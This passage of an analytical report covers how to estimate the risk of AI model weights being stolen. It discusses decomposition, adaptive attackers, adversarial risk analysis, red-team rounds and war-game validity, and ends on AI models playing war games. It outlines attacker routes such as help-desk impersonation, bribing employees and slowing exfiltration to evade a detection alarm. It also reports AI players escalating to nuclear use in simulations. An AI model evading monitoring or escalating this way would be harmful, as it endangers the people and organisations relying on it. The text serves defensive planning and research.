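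Experiments give some support for splitting a question into parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity either directly or by estimating its parts and multiplying them. Multiplying parts improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately when they first gave probabilities conditional on a related event. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) is closer to the developer's problem because it concerns predictions of what opponents will do. Splitting seemed to help more on difficult questions, though one of the four ways of recombining the answers produced forecasts that looked too extreme.

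Whether model weights will be stolen is a difficult question with an extreme and uncertain answer, but nobody has shown that a chain of three probabilities forecasts a theft better than one direct estimate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, points out that much of the research cited in favour of splitting questions used quite different methods from multiplying probabilities to forecast whether an event will happen. The post proposes that a few forecasters run a small experiment to test whether multiplying probabilities improves forecasts.

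The two approaches can check each other, and the researchers told Fabien that they would like to use both. Halstead and Righetti did so for computer worms. Their model separated attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage, and their survey also asked directly about the total. The example developer could ask its three specialists for the yearly chance of theft before showing them its calculation. If they answered 20% and the model gave 6%, the developer would then ask what they had in mind, and one of them might mention inside help. Averaging the two figures to get 13% would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful result of the comparison.

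### Describing uncertainty without a single probability

All these methods describe ignorance with probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this is often a mistake. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which three sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank. This evidence shows only that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Someone might still put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, because that is the share of stars among the sides seen.

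Lohn would report those two limits. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, here 1/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, here 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance. An expert can express these with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

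The example developer has a similar problem with its suppliers' accounts, some of which still accept codes sent by text message. Suppose there are ten accounts and the developer has checked five, of which one accepts text messages. If criminals pick an account at random, the belief that they will find a weak one is 10% and the plausibility is 60%. Based on the accounts it has checked, the developer would estimate the probability at 20%. It would also estimate 20% if it had checked all ten and found two weak ones, but then the belief and the plausibility would both be 20%.

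Lohn's approach becomes harder to use when experts disagree. He considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and who are certain that there will be none for the rest. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales what is left. The combined belief is

(0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4.2%

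Another method, Yager's rule, counts the contradictions as ignorance. It gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, with the 29% between them left as ignorance. The experts together then seem only 68% certain that there will be no catastrophe, compared with about 96% under Dempster's rule.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats both estimates as evidence against a catastrophe. That is reasonable only if the chance was 50% before either expert gave an estimate. If catastrophes of this kind had a known rate of 10%, both estimates would be reasons to raise the probability above that rate, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into about 28%. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. The developer's three specialists all studied the same network, so neither rule suits them. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method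 closer to averaging.

Lohn acknowledges that the various rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice at stating belief than at stating probability. He is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, where he thinks ignorance matters far more than chance. He thinks probability is often appropriate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics. Theft of model weights falls between the two, because criminals steal logins every day but nobody has statistics on groups that have reached a store of model weights.

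#### Intervals and full distributions

Lohn also objects to replacing a single probability with a distribution, because analysts must then choose a shape, such as a bell curve, that they can rarely justify. An interval requires fewer assumptions, but analysts can conclude less from it, as the developer's result shows.

| Form of the result | Thefts a year | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
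| Single estimate | 0.06 | The best guesses are close enough |
| Outer limits | 0.0007 to 4.9 | Each input lies within a factor of 3 of its best guess |
| 90% interval | 0.007 to 0.54 | The inputs are lognormal and their errors are independent |
| Full distribution | Average of 0.15, with a 35% chance that the rate is above 0.1 | The same, and the shape holds even for extreme values |

The outer limits come from setting all four inputs to their lowest values and then to their highest. They hold even if the errors in the inputs are correlated, but a range from one theft in 1,400 years to five a year is too wide to help anyone choose a defence. The 90% interval is more useful, and many readers will find it easier to understand than a curve. But it doesn't show whether values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends, or how bad the remaining 10% of cases could be, and it doesn't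 provide enough information to calculate an average loss.

The developer can test how much the shape of the distribution matters by trying another one. Suppose it keeps the same 90% interval but replaces the lognormal curve with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale and stops abruptly at each end. The average hardly changes, from 0.15 to 0.14 thefts a year, but the chance that the true rate exceeds one theft a year falls from 1.8% to zero. The developer can therefore use the average with some confidence if it trusts the interval. It should not quote the 1.8%, because that figure comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

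## Allowing for attackers who adapt

When the example developer estimated 0.06 thefts a year, it fixed the number of attempts and the chance of each step, as if its own decisions would affect neither. But a thief can find out what the developer has changed, choose another way in, or wait for a better moment. The assumption is better suited to equipment such as a cooling pump, whose chance of failing next year does not depend on what its engineers expect or which other pumps they have just replaced.

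*Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the ways attackers can respond to a new defence. They can switch tactics or targets, hide from the defence, go around it, attack it, put up with it, or reorganise to make up for it. If the example developer made every supplier use a physical security key, a criminal group might bribe an employee, rob another company, or accept that more of its attempts will fail.

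Slowing down can be just as effective. The developer's 25% chance of an undetected copy assumes that thieves send data at the full one megabyte per second for 23 days, with about a 6% chance of discovery each day. Suppose that traffic at half that speed looks more ordinary and cuts the daily chance of discovery to 2%. The copying then takes 46 days, but the chance of finishing undetected rises to 0.98⁴⁶, or about 39%. Halving the speed helps the thieves whenever it cuts the daily chance of discovery by more than half.

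### A company with two paths to defend

A separate invented company, simpler than the example developer, shows what switching can do to an estimate. Attackers can reach its data by path A, which works 6% of the time, or path B, which works 5.5% of the time. In the past, 80% of attacks used path A, so the average success rate was

0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 5.5% = 5.9%

The company then strengthens path A, and attacks on it now succeed only 1% of the time.

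| Situation | Share of attacks using A | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 5.9% |
| After, if nobody switches | 80% | 1.9% |
| After, if half of A's users switch to B | 40% | 3.7% |
| After, if everyone uses B | 0% | 5.5% |

An analyst who kept the old 80% would report that the success rate had fallen by two thirds, but if every attacker moves to path B, it falls by only 7%.

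The work on path A still has value, because strengthening path B to the same standard would now bring the rate down from 5.5% to 1%. Neither repair does much without the other, so judging them one at a time makes the first look nearly useless and the second excellent. Strengthening only path B would have been worse than strengthening only path A. If the attackers who had been using B all moved to A, the rate would rise from 5.9% to 6%, although an estimate that ignored the move would show it falling to 5%.

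Switching may also slow the attackers down. If path B takes twice as long, so that each group makes half as many attempts, the company will suffer about half as many thefts even though the success rate per attempt has hardly changed.

### The bioterrorism model and its critics

The best-documented dispute over this problem is about bioterrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents a terrorist might release. The department's contractor used an event tree, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to release and which target to attack. A briefing from that year, which DHS (2008) later made public, describes the step from analyzing nuclear accidents to analyzing bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

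A US National Research Council committee disagreed in its 2008 review. It accepted that analysts can treat natural disasters as random events, but called it a fundamental problem to treat terrorists' decisions only that way. Experts were basing their estimates on past events, while terrorists look ahead and adapt their tactics to any weakness they see. The committee concluded that the probability of each decision "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also thought that the first attack would change every assumption in the model, so it advised DHS to drop the part on repeated attacks.

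As an invented example, suppose terrorists have ten possible plans. Nine would kill 100 people each, and one would kill 3,000. If experts consider all ten equally likely, the expected number of deaths in an attack is 390, but a group that can recognise the deadliest plan and carry it out will kill 3,000.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, applies the criticism to the attacks of September 11, 2001. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. The example goes a little too far, since the total probability of all plans can be large even when the probability of one exact plan is small. The objection is stronger when analysts use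 the separate figures to rank threats, as DHS did.

The committee recommended that nobody use the DHS model for decisions until its faults had been corrected.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS and others also used a shorter formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three parts, and that a defender cannot work out from its scores how best to divide a budget.

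Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, described an attacker who learns how the defender ranks five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned it. In another of their small examples, an unsure attacker chooses whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

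Secrecy would prevent both of these, but not their next example. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. The obvious answer is to protect heavily against B:

| Defence | Lives saved on average if the attacker simply chooses B | Lives saved on average if the attacker first learns whether B will work |
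|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Light protection against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

If the attacker can research plan B beforehand, there is a 40% chance that they will discover it would fail and switch to plan A. Light protection against both plans is then better, even though nobody's estimate of either plan has changed. A criminal group does the same kind of research when it quietly tests a stolen login before committing to an attack.

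The last of their examples bears on the two-path company. Past attacks of type A succeeded much more often than those of type B, until someone separates the attackers by skill:

| Attackers | Successes using A | Successes using B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If better defences against A pushed those attackers towards B, they would succeed almost twice as often. The two-path company should therefore be wary of assuming that newcomers to path B will succeed 5.5% of the time, which is the rate for the people who used path B before.

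### What the defenders of the model replied

In its response to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also objected to the committee's alternatives because they assumed that terrorists would always find the most damaging plan. DHS argued that even the US government, after years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need data on what damage the terrorists *expected*, which DHS did not have.

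DHS also asked two risk researchers, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to consult seven experts. Five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement rather than replace them. The poll is modest evidence, because the experts did not necessarily know the DHS model and the five who agreed included Garrick and Paté-Cornell, who had helped develop the methods. The critics also had a stake, since committee members had proposed some of the alternatives.

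Von Winterfeldt and Ezell's more substantial answer was that every probability depends on the circumstances. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack under current defences and re-estimate it when those defences change. The two-path company would therefore discard the 80% as soon as it improved the defences on path A. Brown, who had sat on the committee, and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has.

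That is true of the knowledge itself, but analysts can sometimes list what an attacker might discover and average over the possibilities. Brown and Cox did this in their own example by giving the attacker a 40% chance of turning to plan A. But when an expert gives only a single figure, a reader can't tell whether the expert did the same. An organisation that collects such figures should at least ask each expert what they assumed the attacker would know.

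The National Research Council's later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break a risk into parts, but found multiplying them inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Conditional probabilities can account for dependence between the parts, but not as easily for feedback, where a choice that changes one part leads someone to change another. The example developer's chain of steps has the same limitation. It can allow for a stolen login that opens several systems, but not for a thief who changes plans after reading about the new security keys.

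### Game-theoretic models

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The 2008 committee proposed three models that calculate the attacker's choices instead of asking experts for them. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes them.

The simplest model is a decision tree, which resembles an event tree except that the analyst selects the branch with the highest expected damage wherever the attacker has a choice. In the second model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. A computer searches for the investment that leaves the attacker's best option as weak as possible. If the two-path company could either cut path A to 1% or cut both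 paths to 3%, the result would be to cut both, because the attacker's best option would then be 3% instead of 5.5%.

That is a cautious rule, and it assumes that the attacker can see the defences. Where defences can move, hiding them helps. Suppose the company has one monitoring team, which can watch either path each week and cuts the success rate on that path to 1%. An attacker who knows the schedule will always use the other path. If the team instead chooses at random and watches path A with probability *q*, the success rates are

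Path A: *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 6%

Path B: *q* × 5.5% + (1 − *q*) × 1%

The two are equal, at about 3.4%, when *q* is about 53%. The attacker then can't do better by preferring either path. If the attacker fears that the company will predict its choice, it is safest using path A about 47% of the time, because the company then gains nothing by watching one path more than the other. The 47% comes from this calculation, whereas the 80% came from past attacks.

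The committee's third model allows for uncertain figures. Analysts repeatedly draw random values for the success rates and damage, solve the game each time, and count how often each choice is best. This keeps them from dismissing a path that is almost as good as the leading one, such as path B, which had 5.5% against the leader's 6%.

Games can also include several defenders. In the chapter's example, a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Terrorists had checked in the bag in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. Frankfurt and London didn't inspect it because each airport assumed that someone had done so at the start. A company gains less from its own precautions when its partners are careless, so all of them may neglect security even though all would be safer if everyone invested in it. An AI developer that depends on its suppliers' logins has a similar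 problem, which a model with only one defender leaves out.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Most games of this kind assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, knows that the other side knows them, and so on. A company rarely knows that much about the criminals who might rob it. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014) describes it as a way to advise one side, the defender, while treating the attacker's decisions as uncertain. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources, and uses them to work out the attacker's likely choices.

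The two-path company could use it to judge its work on path A. Its analysts estimate that an attempt would cost attackers $20,000 by path A and $100,000 by path B. They think there is a 60% chance that a criminal group could sell the data for $5 million, and a 40% chance that it could get only $1 million. They also think there is a 70% chance that a group will notice the change to path A. A group that doesn't notice will still expect a 6% chance of success there.

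Next, they work out what each kind of group would do if it wanted the largest expected profit. For a group that has noticed the change and has a $5 million buyer, the sums are

Path A: 1% × $5 million − $20,000 = $30,000

Path B: 5.5% × $5 million − $100,000 = $175,000

| Kind of group | Probability | Best choice | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed the change | 30% | Path A | 1% |
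| Has noticed, with a $5 million buyer | 42% | Path B | 5.5% |
| Has noticed, with a $1 million buyer | 28% | Give up | 0% |

The chance that an interested group succeeds is therefore

0.30 × 1% + 0.42 × 5.5% ≈ 2.6%

This lies between the 1.9% for attackers who never adapt and the 5.5% for attackers who all move to B. If the company chose the other defence and cut both paths to 3%, every group would still find path A worth trying, and 3% would succeed. Strengthening A alone now looks slightly better, mainly because some groups would give up. But if the chance of a $5 million buyer were above about 70% instead of 60%, strengthening both would be better again. The company would be unwise to rely heavily on such a small difference.

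The model also doesn't match the record of past attacks. With these figures, every group would have preferred path A before the change, yet a fifth of those attacks used path B. The analysts have left something out, perhaps groups that can use path B easily because they already have a contact at a supplier. Those groups could keep attacking when path A became harder.

Published applications vary widely. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes one that helps a shipowner prepare for pirates. In the model, the owner chooses defences, the pirates decide whether to attack, and the owner responds. Another application, from 2019, involves AI. It protects statistical classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, from people who alter the inputs to fool them. The example developer's alarm for unusual transfers could be such a classifier, and the thief who halves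 the copying speed is altering its input. An analyst would list the speeds and hours the thief could choose, put probabilities on what the thief knows about the alarm, predict the thief's likely choices, and set the alarm to catch them.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) covers accidents as well as attacks, and tests whether the best set of defences stays the best when the assumptions change. The framework is more detailed than standard approaches but requires more analysis. It also still relies on expert judgement. Instead of estimating how often criminals will use path B, experts have to estimate what criminals want, know and pay, and they may know no more about that. Calculating an attacker's best choice also assumes that attackers pursue their aims fairly consistently, so the model will not fit a group that always uses the one technique it knows.

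### Playing several rounds against changed defences

All these models are limited to options that an analyst has already listed, but people playing the attackers can find others. The example developer therefore asks four small red teams to plan how they would obtain a working login, changes its defences in response, and asks them to plan again.

In the first round, three of the four teams use suppliers' accounts that still accept codes by text message. The developer then requires every supplier to use security keys. In the second round, two teams call the help desk, pretend to have lost a key and ask for a replacement. Nobody had examined that procedure, because the text messages had been an easier way in. The developer then makes the help desk call people back on a known number before replacing a key. In the third round, two teams decide to bribe an employee.

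The last move shifts the attack from the outsider scenario to the insider scenario, because the developer classifies attacks by the access they use. If the developer updated only its estimate for outsiders, it would report the risk that moved as a reduction in risk.

A single round, or an exercise with scripted attacks, would not have shown either shift. The 2008 committee similarly criticised TOPOFF 3, a large American terrorism exercise in which defenders responded to attacks scripted in advance. It recommended red teams as a fairly cheap way for decision-makers to learn what they had overlooked about their opponents. It added that red teams reveal vulnerabilities but do not directly settle how to divide money among defences.

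The games also do not show what real attackers will choose. Two of the four teams turned to bribery, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 7% to 93%. Players do not risk prison, and they know the developer has changed something because it has asked them to play again. A real group may never learn of the change, or may already know a corrupt employee. Players who have studied the company twice may also find routes that newcomers would not, so the developer can check the effect of practice by giving the third round to some new teams as well.

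The game's brief also gave the teams only one company to attack. Real criminals can switch to another target, which would make the developer safer and some other firm less safe. To explore this, the organisers could add a second, invented company with weaker defences and a less valuable model. The teams' choice between the two would still depend on the prices the organisers wrote into the brief.

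The developer can use the discoveries without treating the counts as forecasts. It can add the help desk to its attack tree and ask its experts how often the new callback would fail. It can then calculate the risk twice, once with attackers spread across the known routes and once with all of them using the easiest remaining route.

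## Judging whether the results can be trusted

In the example developer's war game, a blue team with the authority to suspend accounts stopped an intruder ten minutes after the first alert. A team working under the current rules decided to wait until morning. The managers can't conclude from these two results that the authority made the difference, because other explanations would also fit.

### Four tests of a war game

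NATO's report on analytical war gaming sets out four tests for a game meant to answer a research question. Could the players use the capability being studied? Could the organisers detect a change? Could they isolate its cause? And does the result carry over to real operations?

The capability here is the written authority to suspend a contractor's account. The game passes the first test because the players knew they had this authority and used it twice. If they had forgotten about it, or if no alert had reached them, the authority would have looked useless even though nobody had tried it. A game about a new alarm for large transfers would fail this test if the red team never tried to copy the weights.

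The game is worse at detecting a change. The note-takers recorded when each team acted, so the organisers could measure the gap in timing, but teams differ even under identical rules. If the authority had no effect and every team had an even chance of suspending the account that night, two teams would still decide differently half the time.

Both teams faced the same intruder and the same alert, so the attack can't explain the difference in results, but the people could. Perhaps the team with the authority also had the more cautious analyst. Assigning the teams at random would not solve this with only two teams, because one of them would still get the cautious analyst, though such differences tend to even out over many teams. The umpires could also have affected the results, because they knew which team had the new authority and may have expected it to do better. The control team could hide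 which team is which by giving the umpires each move without the team's name.

The exercise resembled real operations in that the players were the company's own staff and the on-call list was the real one. But the players expected a theft. They also didn't have to explain a $50,000 loss to angry engineers the next day, so an analyst in a real incident might hesitate to use authority that a player uses freely.

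Improving a war game on one test can make it worse on another. The developer needs many teams to isolate what causes players to act as they do, but it does not have enough security staff to fill them. If it recruits students instead, it can identify the causes of the students' actions more reliably, but it will learn less about its own analysts.

### The kind of knowledge a game produces

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, called knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that a game can at best indicate what could happen in a situation and how some causes might lead to some effects. He based this on the work of John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much about them is unknown. The ranking runs from problems that engineers can calculate, such as how long two terabytes take to cross a connection of known speed, to problems whose important parts are so poorly understood that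 nobody can define them properly. Rubel thought that war games suit the second kind, and that their results are as loosely structured as the problems.

Some things people learn from a game are much firmer than that. In one homeland security game, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they would not get federal help unless they formally requested it. Rubel considered this knowledge "not in the least conditional", since the requirement also existed outside the game. The example developer's unanswered telephone is an equally firm finding once someone has called the number and confirmed it, but the theft that followed in the game is not, because it also depended on three assessors' judgments and the roll of a die.

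Rubel gave a game's outcome more weight when fixed rules produced it. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to its causes. Umpires who decide freely sometimes choose results that lead to the situation the organisers want to study next. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it can't show who would win.

Dice add a problem of their own. In a student game at the Naval War College, a small red force crippled a larger blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which has a probability of

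0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000

A blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Analysts would recognise a freak dice result if they repeated the game a thousand times, but when the game is played only once, every later decision follows from that result.

Pooling games that different people have run does not reliably solve this problem, because a finding can recur without being more trustworthy. Rubel described a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. But the system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and because the same experts attended game after game, their favourite opinions looked like repeated results. Counting events that did happen in the games can also mislead. A type of ship might sink in two games, once because it was vulnerable and once because the umpires wanted to see how the players would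 report a loss. Rubel advised combining what different games reveal about a problem, but attaching no significance to how many times something happened.

Rubel also worried about results that people ignore, which he called "whispers". In a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires reversed a dice roll that had sunk one of their carriers. Rubel thought the umpires were right, because the bombers involved rarely hit ships, though historians often cite the reversal as a sign of arrogance. The serious mistake came when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet, and the planners neither answered nor ordered extra searches in that direction. A company makes a similar mistake if it dismisses a loss as bad luck without asking whether the attack path behind it exists.

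David Banks, academic director of the King's Wargaming Network in London, thinks judging every game as an experiment is too narrow. In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, he distinguishes several purposes a game might have and matches each to a design.

| Purpose | Scenario | Rules | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why one particular game ended as it did | A prominent case | Loose or semi-rigid | A detailed narrative |
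| Find out how causes combine to produce an outcome | A case where the expected causes are strong | Semi-rigid | The conditions, the stages and their effects |
| Organise what people know into a framework | An illuminating case | Loose | The separate factors, and where they meet or conflict |
| Create and compare strategies | A typical case | Rigid | Decisions and outcomes |

The example developer's game fits the second row. Its log can help explain how the delay arose: the alert was ambiguous, the excuse was plausible, the remedy was costly and there was nobody to ask. To compare the two policies properly, the developer would need a game of the kind in the fourth row, with stricter rules and a more ordinary night. Banks warns that one game cannot serve all these purposes coherently.

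In abstracts of his papers on wargaming research, one researcher lists five features that set war games apart from other research methods: they represent something real, people make decisions that have consequences in the game, someone adjudicates, players become immersed, and designers build each game for its purpose. He argues that treating games purely as experiments removes most of these features and cannot explain why some famous games that were nothing like experiments produced useful results. This is a fair objection to rejecting every game that fails a statistical test, but it doesn't help much in deciding which unrepeated games to believe, because people remember the ones that turned out to be right.

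Banks also doubts the usual defence of loose rules, that expert players and umpires will keep a game realistic. The professional designers he interviewed worried about how experts are selected and about bias during play, but tried to deal only with the bias. The example developer could address selection by recording why it chose its three assessors and whom it passed over.

### Records and quality control

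Outsiders can apply these tests only if the organisers keep good records and share them. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the US Department of Defense has had trouble with this. The auditors examined data on the department's games from 2017 to 2021 and watched some of them. They identified 13 principles that the department's organisations commonly use to maintain quality. But the department stored information about games in systems that did not share data, and its organisations did not tell one another about upcoming games. None of the five military services had standard training or qualifications for the people who run games. The department had also never assessed the risks of relying on contractors and outside research centres for its games.

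GAO made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with them. Three are now closed as implemented, covering the training and qualifications of people who run games in the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force. The Army and the Marine Corps have yet to finish the same work. The five recommendations about outside providers, shared data and a common calendar of games are still open, and as of December 2025 the department had given no update on the studies that were supposed to lead to those changes.

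A useful standard for the example developer is whether a stranger could rerun the game from the file. The file therefore needs to include the players' briefs, the rules, every ruling with its source, and the moves the control team prohibited. If the stranger gets a different result, the file should help explain why.

### Experiments with many teams

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 115 teams and 580 players to find out how cyber weapons might affect a nuclear crisis. Many scholars had predicted that a country would be tempted to strike first if it feared hackers could disable its nuclear forces. Others expected uncertainty to make leaders cautious. A third possibility was that leaders would be overconfident in their own hacking and become reckless.

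Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. The researchers randomly gave each team a way to hack the rival's nuclear command network, a known weakness in its own network, both, or neither. Each team wrote a plan for an opening crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions, and then another for a scenario in which the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Playing both took about three hours. The teams had no live opponent or umpire, so the researchers could compare the plans directly.

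| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A way into the rival's network, and a weakness in its own | 38% | 11% |
| A way in only | 41% | 21% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, which contradicts the prediction that fear would lead to a first strike. In the second scenario, the teams with only a weakness were the least likely to put their forces on alert, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. But they created a different kind of risk because some, to make sure they could still retaliate, planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the decision.

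A single game could not have produced this finding. Most teams with a way into the rival's network never used nuclear weapons, so someone watching one game would probably have concluded that the access was harmless. If the team in that game had gone on nuclear alert, the observer might have blamed the access, without knowing that 28% of the teams with neither advantage nor weakness also went on alert.

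Comparing conditions also reduces the effect of faults that all the games share. Rubel noted that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake. If that made every team in the study somewhat bolder, the percentages would all be too high, but the differences between the conditions might still be about right. The differences are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. This reasoning fails if the fault affects some conditions more than others, for example if players are especially keen to try a hacking tool because it is new.

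The nuclear results also come from few teams. If each condition had 28 teams playing the second scenario, 21% is six teams and 11% is three. By an exact test, if the conditions made no difference, a gap at least as wide as six teams to none would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one at least as wide as three to none about 24% of the time. The evidence that access alone encourages nuclear use is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it does so in teams that also had a weakness is thin.

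Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggression to overconfidence. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only a way in used it, as did 92% of those that also had a weakness. But the researchers had told these teams that the attack had "a high probability of success", so using it was not in itself overconfident. A better sign of overconfidence is that a little over 30% of the teams without a way in wrote one into their plans anyway, although the researchers had given them no reason to think it would work.

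The 2023 study deliberately used a very powerful attack, one that could cut off a country's ability to launch nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that a real attack would be unlikely to do this unless the network was highly centralised and had few backups. Schneider (2026) argues that a network's structure determines which cyber operations are feasible and effective. She expects highly centralised command to encourage deliberate escalation, and complexity to make accidents more likely. The 2023 result may therefore not apply to countries with well-distributed networks.

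Another project ran more games by making them shorter and more abstract. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 plays of SIGNAL, a three-player online game that resembles a commercial strategy game, to find out whether "tailored" nuclear weapons would make nuclear use more likely. These are smaller, more precise bombs and bombs designed to disable electronics. Two of the three countries in the game have nuclear weapons. They had only large ones in 209 games, and both large and tailored ones in the other 216. The researchers also put similar scenarios to people in a survey.

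Both the survey and the game suggested that people use the smaller weapons in place of the large ones, but the tailored weapons increased the likelihood of escalation less in the game than in the survey. What people say they would do in a described situation can therefore differ from what they do when rivals are responding to them, which matters to anyone relying on elicited opinions. The comparison doesn't show which method is closer to reality. Reddie and Goldblum recruited players from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and other convenient sources, and these players were competing for points.

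*Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes the practical difficulties of running the game. The developers gave it fixed rules so that it would need no umpires. Thousands of people signed up, but players often waited several minutes because a game could not start until three were online together. Staff took turns on "play duty" to fill empty places. If someone lost their connection, the others could continue with a computer-controlled player, whose moves an analyst would then have to separate from those of the human players.

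Large samples are necessary because real effects are often modest, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed. Suppose the example developer thinks that 30% of teams under its current rules would suspend the account before 3:00, and that the new authority would raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, it would need about 20 teams under each policy. If the true increase were only to 50%, it would need about 90 teams under each policy, or 720 people in total with four players a team.

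A trial that finds no effect needs the same scrutiny. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial from early 2023, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a nuclear rival. The organisers varied what players knew about the rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The players were well suited to the question, but "no observable effect" can mean that the effect is small or that there were too few games to see it. Readers therefore need to know how many games were played and the smallest effect the trial could have detected.

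### AI players

A developer that cannot find 720 people could have AI models play the game instead. It could run a thousand games in a few days, changing one detail at a time and keeping a complete record, but it would be hard to determine what the results measure.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025, about a crisis over a drilling platform in Norwegian waters. ChatGPT 4.0, which newer models have since overtaken, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In its prompt, the institute told the model how much weight to give each part of the Russian state and penalised escalation. Over five turns, the model combined armed coastguard ships, an export ban, a protest at the United Nations and staged news footage. Its moves split the allies between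 those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

The attachés, and four Russia specialists who had not played, recognised much of this as Russian behaviour but found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, whereas real Russian leaders sometimes take dramatic risks. Some participants thought it applied pressure regardless of what NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland.

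Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty in the prompt and partly to training on a broad range of writing, which favours reasonable-sounding answers. If so, Russia would have been just as cautious in another hundred games. The average would precisely measure how this model responds to this prompt, not how Russia would behave. The specialists' approval does not show that the model is accurate either, because a model can behave plausibly without behaving as Russia would. Wolfe concedes that accuracy is inherently difficult to validate.

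A second experiment shows how much can depend on the instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. League and Dawson had expected the crisis to escalate, because the researcher Kenneth Payne had found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

| Version of the game | Result |
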